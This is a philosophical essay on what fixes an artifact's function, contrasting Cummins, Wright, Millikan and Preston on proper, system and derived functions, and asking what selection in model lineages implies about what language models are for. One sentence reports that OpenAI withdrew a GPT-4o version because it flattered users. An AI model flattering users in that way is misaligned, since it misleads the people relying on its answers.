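# Cultural selection and the proper functions of AI models

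## What it means for an object to have a function

The function of an object is, roughly, what it is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, and can openers are for opening cans. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements are true because of what the thing does now, what somebody wants from it, or what earlier things of its kind did. They developed their theories mostly with organs and everyday tools in mind. AI models are a newer, awkward case because developers make them in series, keep some, drop others, and base new ones partly on how the previous ones behaved.

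### Proper functions, system functions and accidental effects

People use dinner plates to hold food, but also to catch water under potted plants and, in a stack, to press moisture out of tofu. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, the philosopher Beth Preston uses cases like these to distinguish two kinds of function. An object's *proper function* is what it is supposed to do. A plate is supposed to hold food, so one too warped to do so is defective. An object's *system function* is the part it now plays in a larger system, whatever its history. A plate has the system function of catching water when it sits under a pot of wet soil on a windowsill. The clatter a plate makes when somebody drops it in the sink is an *accidental effect*, unless somebody finds a system in which the clatter plays a part.

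An object can have both kinds of function at once, and they can even be the same function. At dinner, holding food is both what the plate is for and the part it plays in the meal. When the plate is under the plant or broken, it is still for holding food, but it no longer plays that part.

The idea of a system function comes from Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). Cummins thought that when scientists talk about functions, they are explaining how a larger system does something. An assembly line can make a product because each station can do its task and the tasks happen in the right order. A station's function is whichever of its abilities we cite in that explanation. More exactly, a part *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *s* when *x* can do *F* there, and a correct analysis of some ability of *s* relies on *x*'s ability to do *F*. Functions are therefore relative to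 a system and to the ability being explained. The heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how the circulatory system moves food, oxygen and waste around the body. Cummins thought that calling the heart a noise-maker sounds wrong only because nobody normally explains anything by the noise. If some psychological disposition turned out to depend on hearing a regular thump, he says, the description would not sound odd.

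Cummins's account counts many effects as functions, perhaps too many, and he addressed this worry himself. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and these sounds add up to a bodily hum. The heart accounts for the throb in the hum, so making a throbbing noise might seem to be one of its functions. Cummins answers that such an analysis is interesting only to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's, different in type from it, and combined in a complicated way. Explaining the hum as a sum of smaller noises does badly on all three. But then the line between a function and a mere effect is a matter of degree, and depends on what the investigator wants to explain.

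Cummins also set aside the intentions of designers and users. He argued that brains and organisms have no designers, and that the real function of a social institution or complex computer may well differ from the intended one.

### Malfunction

On Cummins's account, a thing must be able to do *F* to have *F* as its function, so a heart that can no longer pump no longer has pumping as its system function. Yet a cardiologist would say that the heart is failing at something. The notion of a proper function is meant to capture what the heart is failing to do.

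In *Biofunctions*, Ruth Millikan contrasts clouds with ears. The system function of cumulus clouds in the cycle that refills lakes and rivers is to produce rain, but nothing in that cycle counts as a malfunction, and a cloud that drifts off without raining is not defective. A deaf ear still has the proper function of hearing, which it fails to perform. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Marc Artiga uses the example of a laptop fan, which regularly makes noise, though making noise is not its function. The fan is supposed to cool the computer, and it malfunctions if it does not.

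Philosophers mark this feature by calling proper functions "normative", a word that can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that those who use the word this way usually mean only that malfunction is possible. This implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. For example, a landmine that fails to explode has malfunctioned, even though the failure is good for the people nearby. Millikan compares this kind of norm to a numerical average, which particular cases can also depart from without any suggestion that the departure is bad.

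A thing's proper function doesn't have to be what it usually does. Mihnea Capraru points out in *Teleological functional explanations* that most fire alarms never need to warn of a dangerous fire, and Millikan gives the example of sperm, most of which never fertilise an egg. A thing with no defect can also fail to perform its function because its surroundings are wrong. Millikan notes that a washing machine depends on a level floor, a particular electric current, hot and cold water, and clothes that have a reasonable amount of ordinary dirt on them and aren't soaked in wet tar. A machine with no defect may wash nothing on a steep slope, but its function is still to wash.

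### The etiological idea

If a thing can have a function it is unable to perform, the function cannot depend on what that particular thing does. An etiological account instead derives a thing's function from the causal history, or etiology, that explains why things of its kind exist.

The heart is the standard example. It regularly pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, so a function must be more than something an object does regularly. Animals with hearts survived and reproduced because their hearts pumped blood, and their offspring inherited hearts. Pumping therefore helps to explain why hearts exist today. The noise does not, because a silent heart that pumped would have served those ancestors just as well. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping because it shares the same line of descent as healthy hearts.

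Millikan makes this precise with a distinction from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. The hearts that spread were noisy, but there was selection *for* an effect only if the items spread because of that effect, rather than because of something else that accompanied it. This requires that some items had the relevant trait and others lacked it, and that the trait affected which of them left copies.

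Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical version of the idea in the 1970s. He proposed that the function of *X* is *Z* when *X*'s being there results in *Z* and *X* is there because it results in *Z*. He meant this to cover both organs and artifacts. The encyclopedia article on mental content describes two problems with this formula. First, if *X* has to result in *Z*, it is hard to see how a malfunctioning heart that pumps nothing can have pumping as its function. Second, suppose a man grips an electrified pole. The current runs through him because he is holding on, and he is holding on because the current keeps him from letting go. By the formula, the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. Wright conceded the case and added a requirement that the effect be good in some sense, which for organs he took to mean adaptive. Most of his successors have instead dropped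 the first condition and replaced the vague "because" with selection. On their view, the man's grip has no such function, because it was not copied from an earlier grip or selected over other grips.

A historical account of function also needs a rule for how much history counts. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that once spread because they were good for flying, but nobody thinks flippers are for flying now. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore tie functions to recent selection, so that a trait can lose an old function and gain a new one. "Recent" can cover many generations for organs, but the choice of cutoff will matter a lot for products that a company replaces every few months.

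Cummins rejected the whole approach. He argued that what the heart does is causally irrelevant to its being there, and so can't explain its presence. He allowed one exception. "To cast a shadow that tells the time" does explain why a sundial has a gnomon, but only because it gives the reason someone had for putting it there. Suppose instead that the gnomon is a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic, and that the local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time may still be its function, but that doesn't explain how the stone got there.

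Millikan thinks this was probably a mistake about hearts, and her reply seems right. If a trait spread because of some effect, at least some ancestors must have survived or reproduced only because they had it, and the present animal would not exist without those ancestors. Genes also explain the heart's presence, but this is no objection, since nothing has a single cause. Millikan still thinks system functions help to explain how the body works, while proper functions help to explain why its parts are there.

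In a footnote, Cummins argues that even a designed object is there because its designer believed it would do the job, not because it actually does it. The nearest he could come to an exception was a designer who notices a similar thing doing the job in a similar system, concludes that another one would do it too, and so puts one in. Cummins doesn't take this case further, but it is a fair description of how most plates come about, and of a good deal of engineering. In such cases, the performance of earlier objects shapes the next one by influencing what somebody believes.

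### Three places an artifact's function could come from

Etiological accounts of organ function have no rival explanation based on intention, because nobody intended hearts to exist. For an artifact, there are three candidates for what determines its function.

One possible source of an artifact's function is the designer's intention. Karen Neander, who defends an etiological account of organs, thinks artifacts work differently. On her view, an artifact has a function if its designer believes or hopes it will have a certain effect and chooses it for that purpose. What the designer intends a thing to do is its *design function*. A second possible source is the user's intention, which Neander's view also covers, since a person who hammers in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the heel a function. The third is the history of the kind of object. Potters and factories have kept copying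 plates because earlier plates held food, so holding food could be the function of a new plate whatever its maker or user intends.

People seldom notice that an object's function could come from several sources, because in ordinary cases they all give it the same function. When the sources conflict, an appeal to "the intention behind it" leaves open whose intention counts. Barry Allen's review of Preston's 2012 book *A Philosophy of Material Culture* highlights her objection that designer, producer and user are different people whose intentions may conflict. Accounts based on history also have trouble with new inventions. The first zipper had no ancestors, yet it seems to have been for fastening clothes. Some theorists therefore combine the sources. Millikan (1989) allows a thing to get its function either from copying or from whatever produced it, so her account includes human intentions.

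A variation on the plate example shows how the candidate accounts of function can disagree. Suppose people stop eating off a certain heavy glazed plate but buy it in quantity to put under plants. The manufacturer sees only the sales figures, still describes the plate as tableware, and keeps the mould in use because the plates sell. The plates are for food if the designer's intention determines their function, and for plants if the buyers' intentions do. If history determines it, the plates were originally for food, but after enough production runs that happened only because earlier plates caught water well, there is a case that they are now for catching water, even if nobody at the factory intended that.

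### How developers make, test and replace a language model

A language model is a program that produces text. Its output depends on its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that each give the strength of one connection in a network. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets these numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers start by running the network over billions or trillions of examples while the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This stage, *pre-training*, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains broad information but is not yet suited to any particular job.

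*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. The developer may train the model on a set of good answers, or on the outputs of another model, which is called *distillation*. In another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. Developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the model meets their specifications. Then they release it, often as part of a larger product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components.

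Developers usually keep changing a model after they release it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about the model's first year in ChatGPT. For an update, the company often tests many small changes to the training separately, combines them into a new model and evaluates that model before launch. Some of the example answers used in training come from existing models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it flattered users, and began working on the training methods behind it, as the company explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

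At each of these points, a developer, a test or a market selects among candidate models, called *variants*. Over time, this selection produces a *model lineage*, a series in which later models inherit weights, data, training methods or behaviour from earlier ones.

Several of the distinctions drawn for plates and hearts carry over easily to AI models. Somebody who practises Spanish with a chatbot gives it a system function in their studies. Its design function is what its developer intended, perhaps to be a general assistant. The heat from the chips is an accidental effect. Proper function is harder to apply, because Cummins, Wright and Millikan developed their views for organs, tools and words, and applying the etiological idea to language models extends it beyond the cases they discussed. Still, language models have at least a rough counterpart to the history of the heart. An earlier model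 does something that users like or that scores well on a test, the developer keeps that variant and drops the others, and the next model inherits much from it. If later models exist because earlier ones had certain effects, are those effects what the models are for, whatever a given user wants from them?

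## Millikan's account of proper functions in artifacts

The effects of earlier AI models may determine what later models are for, depending on what counts as copying and how an effect has to explain a thing's existence. Ruth Millikan worked out both points in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). The book is mainly about language and the mind, but Millikan needed a notion of function that would cover organs, tools, words and customs, so she used "biological" loosely in the title.

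Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) condenses two chapters of definitions into two ways a thing can get a proper function. It has a *direct proper function* if it is a copy of earlier things and exists because of what those things did. It has a *derived proper function* if it was produced by something that already has a function and normally performs that function by making things of this sort. An ordinary screwdriver has a function of each kind, and the two are usually the same.

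### Copying and families

In Millikan's 1984 book, one thing is a *reproduction* of another if they share some property, a natural law explains why they share it, and the influence runs from the original to the copy. If the original had been different in that respect, the copy would have been correspondingly different. A black-and-white photocopy reproduces the words on a page, because different words on the page would have produced different words on the copy. It doesn't reproduce the colour of the paper, because the copy would have come out on white paper even if the original had been on blue.

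Things can look alike without being copies of each other. *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a course handout on Millikan's book, gives the example of mass-produced goods, which copy the prototype behind the production line rather than one another. If a worker bends one screwdriver, the next still comes out straight. Last year's screwdrivers are therefore siblings of this year's, and the ancestors of both are the prototype and whatever older tools its designer copied. This hardly matters for screwdrivers, which have plenty of older ancestors, but it could matter for a product with a short history. Whether AI models copy one another in this sense is a separate question.

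Things that share features because they were repeatedly copied from the same original form a *first-order reproductively established family*. Screwdrivers and genes both form such families. Hearts don't, because a scar on a mother's heart doesn't reappear in her child's. Parents pass on copies of genes, and one function of those genes is to build hearts. Millikan therefore places hearts in a *higher-order* family, which consists of similar items that members of another family have the function of producing.

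Millikan deliberately keeps the rule for belonging to a higher-order family loose. A heart that never beats still belongs if the process that produced it was close enough to the one that has produced working hearts, and she doesn't define how close. This lets the family include defective members, which a rule based on resemblance could not do reliably. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one. A broken can opener belongs with other can openers because of where it came from, and Millikan thinks it is absurd to ask what something would have to look like to count as a can opener that doesn't work.

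### The comparative clause

Suppose *m* is an item with some copied character *C*, such as a shape. In the 1984 book, *F* is a direct proper function of *m* when:

1. Some of *m*'s ancestors did *F*.
2. Over some set *S* of actual cases, which includes those ancestors and also things without *C*, having *C* correlated positively with doing *F*, partly because *C* caused *F* in the ancestors.
3. This correlation is part of a legitimate explanation of why *m* exists, either because it led directly to the copying of *m* or because it made *m*'s family spread.

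The comparison with things that lack *C* is easy to overlook. It means that *F* was more frequent among the things in *S* with *C* than among those without it:

*P*(*F* | *C*) > *P*(*F* | not *C*).

For a screwdriver in a hardware shop, *C* is its stiff, flat-ended blade and *F* is turning screws. Its ancestors turned screws. The comparison set contains those ancestors and the coins, knife tips and fingernails that people have tried on screws, which did worse because they lacked such a blade. People kept making tools with flat blades because those tools turned screws, so the difference helps explain why this screwdriver is in the shop. Turning screws is therefore its direct proper function.

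Millikan uses cyclical processes to show that a history of self-perpetuation isn't enough to give a trait a function. In the water cycle, for example, rain fills lakes, the lakes evaporate, and more rain falls, so each stage helps bring about later stages like itself. To have a function, a trait must also have won out over actual competitors because of what it did. Comparing a trait with its competitors also rules out many incidental effects of tools. A screwdriver can hold down a sheet of paper, but so can most of its rivals, so this ability doesn't explain why flat blades spread. If every screwdriver had a yellow handle, yellow handles would correlate with turning screws, but the colour would not cause the turning.

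The definition requires only that a "critical mass" of actual uses succeeded, not that every screwdriver, or even most of them, succeed. An item can also have several functions at once, because it can have more than one explanation. If some people buy screwdrivers to open paint tins, and makers produce more of them as a result, then opening tins has some claim to be a direct function too. In discussing biological traits, Millikan considers how large such a contribution must be and recommends not asking, because no theory would benefit from a precise cutoff. That seems reasonable for organs, but it leaves borderline cases unresolved when somebody needs to know what a particular product is for.

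Philosophers also disagree about how much selection can explain. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, illustrates the dispute with tigers. Suppose that tigers without stripes starved because their prey saw them coming. Selection then explains why most tigers are striped, but it is less clear whether it explains why any particular tiger is. Sober concludes that it explains only the overall pattern, since a striped tiger's ancestors had stripes all along and the deaths of other tigers didn't give them any. Matthen has argued that it explains the individual case as well. Millikan's definition is probably compatible with either view, since it requires an explanation of why the item exists and allows that explanation to include the spread of the item's family. The individual case may even be easier to explain for tools than for tigers, because somebody who makes a screwdriver because the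 last one worked would not have made it if the last one had been useless.

Millikan's example of household screwdrivers in the 1984 book also shows how thought enters into direct functions. She describes the makers as knowing what screwdrivers do and copying them for that reason. But none of the three conditions requires anyone to know why a tool has spread.

### Normal conditions

A thing that is not defective can still fail to perform its function if its surroundings are wrong. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, to specify the right surroundings. Kingsbury explains in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that a *Normal explanation* is an account of how things of a kind have performed their function in the past. The most basic version shows how performance followed from the structure of these things, natural laws, and the conditions that held in as many of the past successes as possible.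 Those conditions are the *Normal conditions*. For the heart, they include connected blood vessels and electrical impulses, but not whatever produces the impulses. For a screwdriver, they would include a screw with a slot of the right size, material that will take the screw, and a hand that presses and turns.

Millikan argues that these conditions can only be identified historically, as the conditions in which the dispositions of mice actually helped mice to survive. Defining them as the conditions in which a thing works properly would be circular, because "properly" is what needs explaining. They can't be average conditions either. If somebody threw every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space, average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, where Amos would mainly be disposed to explode. And they can't be the conditions that would be best for Amos, since those would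 include a world without cats.

Normal conditions may be rare, and a thing can sometimes produce its result without them. Kingsbury imagines somebody taking pity on a bright green chameleon on a brown log and moving it to the grass. Its colour now hides it, but not in the way chameleons' colours have historically hidden them.

### The chameleon's new shade of brown

Every function described so far comes from ancestors that did the same thing. Suppose a chameleon settles on a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever sat on, and its skin turns that shade. The new colour copies no earlier colour, so it has no direct proper function, yet it seems to be for hiding the chameleon.

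Millikan's solution starts with the mechanism in the skin that rearranges the pigment. Its ancestors spread because they matched skin to background, whatever the background was. Making that match is a *relational proper function*, a function of producing something that stands in a certain relation to something else. It is an ordinary direct function. Similarly, an adding machine displays a different number each time, but it always gives the sum of what somebody enters.

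When a chameleon sits on a new shade of brown, the mechanism that colours its skin has the job of producing that shade. Millikan calls this an *adapted proper function*, because it comes from the mechanism's general job, matching skin to background, applied to the present background. The brown skin then has a *derived proper function*, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. The skin gets this function from the mechanism, which hides the animal by colouring it.

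Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, gives the general rule that a product inherits a function from its producer if the producer performs that function by first making the product and the product came about in roughly the Normal way. Only functions further along the same chain pass to the product. For instance, blood carries both oxygen and hormones, but carrying one is not a step towards carrying the other, so neither function could be inherited through the other.

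Learning works the same way. In Millikan's example, young sea otters inherit a mechanism for learning to eat whatever their mothers eat. A pup whose mother eats sea urchins acquires a state whose derived function is to make it collect and eat urchins. Another pup with the same mechanism, whose mother eats abalone, learns to eat abalone. Such mechanisms can also produce further mechanisms with their own relational functions, so behaviour that looks new may still get its function from an older mechanism.

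### A can opener on a new principle

Millikan thinks human intentions get their functions in this way too. People have evolved mechanisms that form concepts, beliefs and desires from experience. A particular desire may be new in history, but on Kingsbury's account of Millikan its function is still to help bring about its own fulfilment. For example, the function of a desire to eat is to get the person who has it to eat.

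An inventor who wants a better way to open cans than using a knife may form an intention to build a device for it. The function of this intention is to bring about a device that opens cans, and it normally does this by leading the inventor to make one. The device therefore inherits the function of opening cans, even if it works on an entirely new principle and looks unlike anything made before.

The can opener needn't work, either. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin, the boy in the Winnie-the-Pooh stories, who says that the train brake he made is a very good brake but hasn't worked yet. It's funny that he calls it very good, but nobody objects to his calling it a brake. If the can opener does work and other people copy it for that reason, the copies will have opening cans as a direct function as well as a derived one. The first zipper also had a derived function, because its maker wanted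 it to fasten things.

On Millikan's view, the inventor's intention gives the first can opener its function. Unlike theorists who stop at the intention, she also explains why intentions have purposes, by appealing to a history of selection in human minds rather than among can openers. Her account of inventions therefore depends on her account of the mind. Someone who doubts that intentions get their purposes from evolution can still accept what she says about copied screwdrivers, but needs another explanation of the first can opener's function.

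It is less clear whether a user's intention can give an existing tool a new function. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a commentary on her work, holds that a screwdriver picked up to drive a particular screw inherits the function of driving that screw. But the 1989 definition gives derived functions to things that a purposive device produces, and the user hasn't produced the screwdriver. On a stricter reading, the user's intention gives a function to the act of turning the screw, but to the tool only if the user makes or alters it.

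### When the two sources disagree

According to the 1984 book, the functions a tool's designer intended are always derived functions of the tool. When people have also copied a tool because it succeeds at something, Millikan says that this function is usually the same as the intended one. Her clearest examples of the two kinds of purpose differing involve language. A word survives because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, but each speaker also uses it for a purpose of their own. Somebody who says "Great!" when the car won't start is complaining with a word that spread as a way to express approval.

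A stage prop would be a similar case among tools. Suppose a theatre company casts an exact copy of a screwdriver in soft metal. The makers intend it only to look right to the audience, so looking right is its derived function. The prop also copies a shape that spread because tools with that shape turned screws, so there is a good case that turning screws is its direct function. If the blade buckles against a screw, the prop fails at turning screws but may still perform its derived function perfectly.

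Millikan's definitions don't rank direct functions above derived ones, or the reverse. She also denies that a biological device has a single function that is *the* proper function. She doesn't discuss the case of the plates that buyers put under their plants, but under her definitions, holding food would be their derived function, since the manufacturer still intends them as tableware. Catching water could also become a direct function, once earlier plates' success at it helped to explain why the factory kept producing them. The manufacturer's account of what the plates are for would then be correct but incomplete.

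A direct function also need not benefit the people who do the copying. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of lecture notes on one of her later books, suggests that people may pass on some ideas because they are useful and others, perhaps including astrology, because the ideas exploit them. According to the notes, one way to tell these cases apart is to identify mechanisms in people that help pass on ideas for specific purposes, such as cooperation. The three conditions for a direct function don't distinguish these cases by themselves, because an effect can explain why something spreads whether or not anyone benefits.

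### A theoretical definition

Critics have often objected that Millikan's definition isn't what people mean by "function". They argue that a claim about the heart's function can't be a claim about selection, because William Harvey discovered in the seventeenth century what the heart does without knowing about natural selection. Larry Wright and several others raised this objection against evolutionary definitions in general.

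Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, and isn't meant to describe what people have in mind when they use the word "function". People could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry, and Harvey could likewise recognise a function without knowing what makes something a function. The definition has to fit what underlies the cases people recognise, and Millikan claims that it does so for organs, deliberate actions, tools, words and customs.

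If scattered molecules happened to come together into an exact double of you, the double would have no ancestors and no maker, so on Millikan's definition its heart would not have the proper function of pumping blood. Many people find this absurd, since its heart would pump just as well as yours. Millikan accepts the result and compares the double to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold without being gold. She argues that in the actual world, nothing that complex and well organised has ever appeared without the right history.

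This reply weakens objections that rely on invented cases, but it leaves the definition open to real ones. If people found things that plainly had functions but lacked the required history, Millikan could not dismiss them as mere possibilities. As a fallback, she would keep the definition even if it were a pure stipulation, because it is useful in explaining other things. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, likewise describe it as a definition to judge by the success of the theory of mind and language built on it. By that standard, calling a tool's function "proper" in Millikan's sense doesn't by itself settle what the tool is for in the everyday sense.

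### Are derived functions an extra?

Preston rejected derived functions in a 1998 article, arguing in part that they don't belong to the same theory as direct ones. Millikan responded the next year in "Wings, Spoons, Pills, and Quills". In the passages Roloff quotes, she calls the terms "adapted" and "derived" a "useful nomenclature" for something the original definition already covers. If a mechanism can have the function of producing a relation, then it has a more specific job in each setting, and its products have a role in that job. Every proper function therefore goes back to some history of selection.

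Millikan later made a similar point against Preston, using the example of a dog that fetches the newspaper. Millikan sees the dog's mouth as performing its old function of carrying things, applied to objects that this dog has learned to carry, although carrying newspapers may look like a new function.

The argument works well for the dog but less well for artifacts. The older function behind a can opener is something like making what people intend to make, and a corkscrew has the same function behind it. Only the content of the inventor's intention distinguishes the two. The general mechanism may have evolved, but finding out what a particular new device is for still requires knowing what its maker intended.

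Critics have continued to press Preston's objection. The philosopher Justin Garson grants that derived functions give the right results, but finds it inelegant to exclude uncopied things from the core theory and then account for them separately. Roloff replies that the theory does not treat them separately, since relational functions are ordinary direct functions and derived functions follow from them. Garson also doubts that the approach can explain how people think about novelties such as communism, given that a bee's dance can vary in only a few ways. Roloff answers that the dance is a limited system, while the mechanisms by which people form concepts can adapt to almost anything people encounter.

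Capraru objects that direct and derived functions have different grounds, using an ordinary pen as an example. Unlike a chameleon's skin, a pen fresh from the factory doesn't match anything around it. Roloff accepts that pens have no relational function but doesn't see this as a problem, because a theory can be unified without making every function relational. For a newly invented pen, there is another answer in the spirit of Millikan's account. The pen may not match its surroundings, but it either matches or fails to match what its inventor intended.

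The hardest case in this debate involves drugs. The brain normally strengthens a habit when dopamine signals that an action has been rewarding. Drugs such as nicotine release dopamine directly, so they can strengthen the habit of taking them without any such reward. Garson and David Papineau argue that a habit formed this way can't get a derived function from the normal learning system. Roloff thinks it can, because Millikan only requires a product to come about in a way that approximates the Normal one. Millikan needs that allowance anyway, or there could be no false beliefs, since on her view beliefs are products of mechanisms whose function is to produce true ones. And in the drug case the strengthening mechanism still works, although the source of the dopamine is unusual. But Millikan doesn't define how close the approximation must be, so it is unclear on her theory how far a process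 can go wrong before its products stop inheriting its functions.

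## Preston's account and market versions of it

Beth Preston avoids the problems with derived functions by not using them. In "Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?" (1998), she combines Millikan's direct proper functions, which come from a history of copying, with Cummins's system functions, which come from the role a thing currently plays in a system. Preston thinks artifacts have both kinds of function, and that neither kind requires a separate appeal to the maker's intentions.

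### Why Preston keeps two kinds of function

According to MacIntyre's *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* (2015), Preston, like Millikan, uses system functions to explain how a system works and proper functions to explain why its parts are there. A part's system function can differ from its proper function, even in organs. Biologists call a structure an *exaptation* when it does something useful that it didn't evolve to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of pigeons that peck buttons for a food reward, which is not what beaks evolved for. Such cases are fairly rare among organs, but people use tools for unplanned purposes all the time.

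Preston thinks a spoon gets its proper function in much the same way as a wing does. *Function and forethought in design* (Bamford 2021) quotes the passage where she draws the parallel. A trait that helps an animal reproduce thereby ensures its own reproduction. People also reproduce artifacts that succeed, and the history of that reproduction is one of manufacture and distribution by trade or sale. People kept making and buying spoons because earlier spoons carried soup to somebody's mouth, so that is what a new spoon is for. This explanation doesn't depend on what the maker of the new spoon intended.

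### The case against derived functions

In her 1998 objection to derived functions, Preston reads Millikan as having widened the notion so that a device can pass on a function to something it merely uses, as well as to something it produces. Glasses have the direct function of correcting vision, and they do this partly by resting on a nose, so on the wider notion noses have the proper function of holding up glasses. A nose that glasses slide off would then be defective, but there is nothing wrong with such a nose.

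MacIntyre describes the result as a dilemma for Millikan. If she accepts the wider notion, a thing can have a proper function without a history of selection, although that history was supposed to explain how malfunction is possible. If she rejects it, her theory leaves out exaptations and, in Preston's view, most artifact functions.

Millikan replied that Preston had misread her. She said she had never counted these wider functions as proper functions, and that artifacts get their derived functions from the people who make them, not from those who use them. This seems to answer the example of the noses, but not Preston's complaint, developed in 2003 and in her later book *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, that it is arbitrary to favour the designer's intention over the user's. A designer's intention is supposed to be enough to give a new can opener its function, but somebody who picks up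 a shoe to hammer in a nail has an intention too. If that intention also gives the shoe a proper function, then every passing use creates a proper function, and a shoe too soft for hammering is defective. If it doesn't, somebody has to explain what is special about designers.

Millikan answers that derived functions come only from whatever produced the thing. This matters on an etiological account because what produced an object bears on why it exists. Preston, however, treats a proper function as a social fact about a type of object. On her view, one person's reason for making a particular object has no more authority than another person's reason for using it.

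### The first item of a new kind

Preston's account has no derived functions, so it implies that the first item of a truly new kind has no proper function, and she accepts this. In a 2003 passage that Bamford quotes, she argues that an individual designer lacks both the knowledge and the control needed to settle the matter. Whether other people will reproduce the device, and for what use, depends on later social processes. In *Of marigold beer* (2003), a reply to the philosophers Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes, Preston recommends giving up their demand that a theory assign the intuitively right functions to novel artifacts.

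Suppose somebody carefully designs and makes a new sort of can opener, but nobody ever uses it. If Preston is right, there is no sense in which its function is to open cans. Many philosophers, including Millikan, find this deeply counterintuitive.

Preston can reply that a prototype that works still has a system function, because it plays a part in a wider cultural arrangement of storing food in cans and getting it out again, and that a prototype that doesn't work has no function of either kind. Bamford objects that an opener might work while the wider arrangement fails, perhaps because the cans dent too easily. The opener would then lose its system function but still work, so Bamford thinks that calling it a working opener relies on somebody's intention. But system functions are relative to the system we choose to explain. If we choose a person opening one undented can, the opener keeps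 its function. The failed prototype is the harder case, since no choice of system will give it the function of opening cans.

Preston also thinks that truly new artifacts are rare. She counts something as a copy even if it differs slightly from the original, and she holds that inventors mostly make small changes to existing types of things. An opener with a new kind of handle therefore inherits its proper function from older openers. Preston suggests that people may credit all prototypes with proper functions because so many are slight variations on existing things. Bamford replies that designers build prototypes to test new ideas, and that a change can be radical even when it starts from something familiar. Abstract painting, for example, shocked people largely because it was supposed to be art.

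This disagreement is partly about how much a thing can change and still be a copy, and Preston's theory needs an answer. If a copy can differ greatly from the original, almost everything has a proper function, but an inherited function may have little to do with what is new about the object. If a copy must closely match the original, many inventions have no proper function until people copy them. Extending her account to AI models would raise the same choice, because a developer may keep most of an earlier model's training methods while adding an ability that no earlier model had.

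The philosopher Françoise Longy has proposed another way for prototypes to get functions. In her example, a laboratory crash-tests several triggers for car airbags, and M12 performs best. Longy says that M12 now has a function, because its real effects led people to choose it over the others. Bamford doubts this. The laboratory had a reason to test M12 as an airbag trigger only because somebody had already intended it to be one. The manufacturer may also choose M6, which did worse in the tests but is cheaper to install. And a test predicts how a trigger will perform in real cars, whereas natural selection works on what organisms actually do.

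The last of these objections seems weaker than the others, since a crash test has real effects even if it is not a real crash. Strictly speaking, the test selects for performance in the test. Preston would probably require more than a test result, because her account depends on what people go on to do with a type of object. Developers test candidate language models before releasing them, so Longy's view would let a model acquire a function earlier than Preston's would.

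### How a new use becomes a proper function

When somebody fills a used plastic drinks bottle with seed and hangs it in the garden, the bottle has the system function of feeding birds. Its proper function is still to hold drinks, because that is why factories make such bottles. This need not change even if all the neighbours do the same. But if the use spreads and a manufacturer starts to make plastic bottles specifically as bird feeders, people are reproducing the bottles for the new use, and on Preston's account feeding birds can become their proper function.

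MacIntyre, who gives this example from Preston's 1998 article, says that even the manufactured feeders have a system function, and interprets Preston as thinking the same of most artifacts. This reading is hard to reconcile with Preston's comparison of spoons and wings. If manufacturers make the bottles because earlier ones fed birds, the bottles have the kind of history that Preston thinks gives a thing a proper function.

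A use can be common without having this effect. MacIntyre mentions old-fashioned irons that people use as bookends and pipe cleaners that they use in craftwork. If reproduction is the test, the two cases may well differ. Nobody is likely to make more old-fashioned irons because people use them as bookends, but a factory that sells pipe cleaners to craft shops will make more because people use them for craftwork.

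Preston uses such changes to argue against designers' authority. If a designer's intention always settled what a thing was for, designers could never be wrong about it, yet later innovators often overturn the functions earlier ones had in mind. MacIntyre gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a putty for cleaning wallpaper and later became a toy. Both uses help explain why people kept producing it, but play is the more recent and more successful one. The argument works against the view that a designer's intention fixes an artifact's function forever, but it doesn't refute Millikan, who allows the toy to gain a direct function that its first designer never thought of.

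### Why "selection" and "fitness" fit artifacts badly

In 1998 Preston still described artifacts in terms close to biology. By the time of *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* (2009), she thought borrowing from biology could go wrong in two ways. A biological concept may fail to pick out the right functions, as she argues selection does, or it may have no counterpart in culture, as she argues is true of fitness.

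The concept of fitness is hard to apply to a plate. A heart contributes to an animal's fitness, which is roughly its ability to survive and leave offspring. But a plate isn't part of anything that has offspring, and plates aren't the reason their owners have children. If we defined the fitness of plates as their tendency to multiply, saying that they multiplied because they were fit would explain nothing.

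Selection does seem to have a counterpart, since people choose some plates over others, but it is unclear whether those choices reveal what plates are for. MacIntyre discusses a general version of this problem, which Cummins raised in 2002. When selection favours one wing over another, both kinds of wing usually enable flight already, so enabling flight can't explain why one was favoured. Similarly, a factory may replace a heavy plate with a lighter one because the lighter one costs less to ship, though both hold food equally well. If we identified the plate's function by asking why it was selected, we might conclude that its function is to be cheap to ship rather than to hold food.

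We can answer this with Millikan's comparative clause if the rivals include flat stones as well as other plates. But the result then depends on which rivals we include, and if we compare only close competitors, we may miss the main function. This is a serious concern for language models, since a new model may be cheaper or faster than its predecessor, though both can answer questions.

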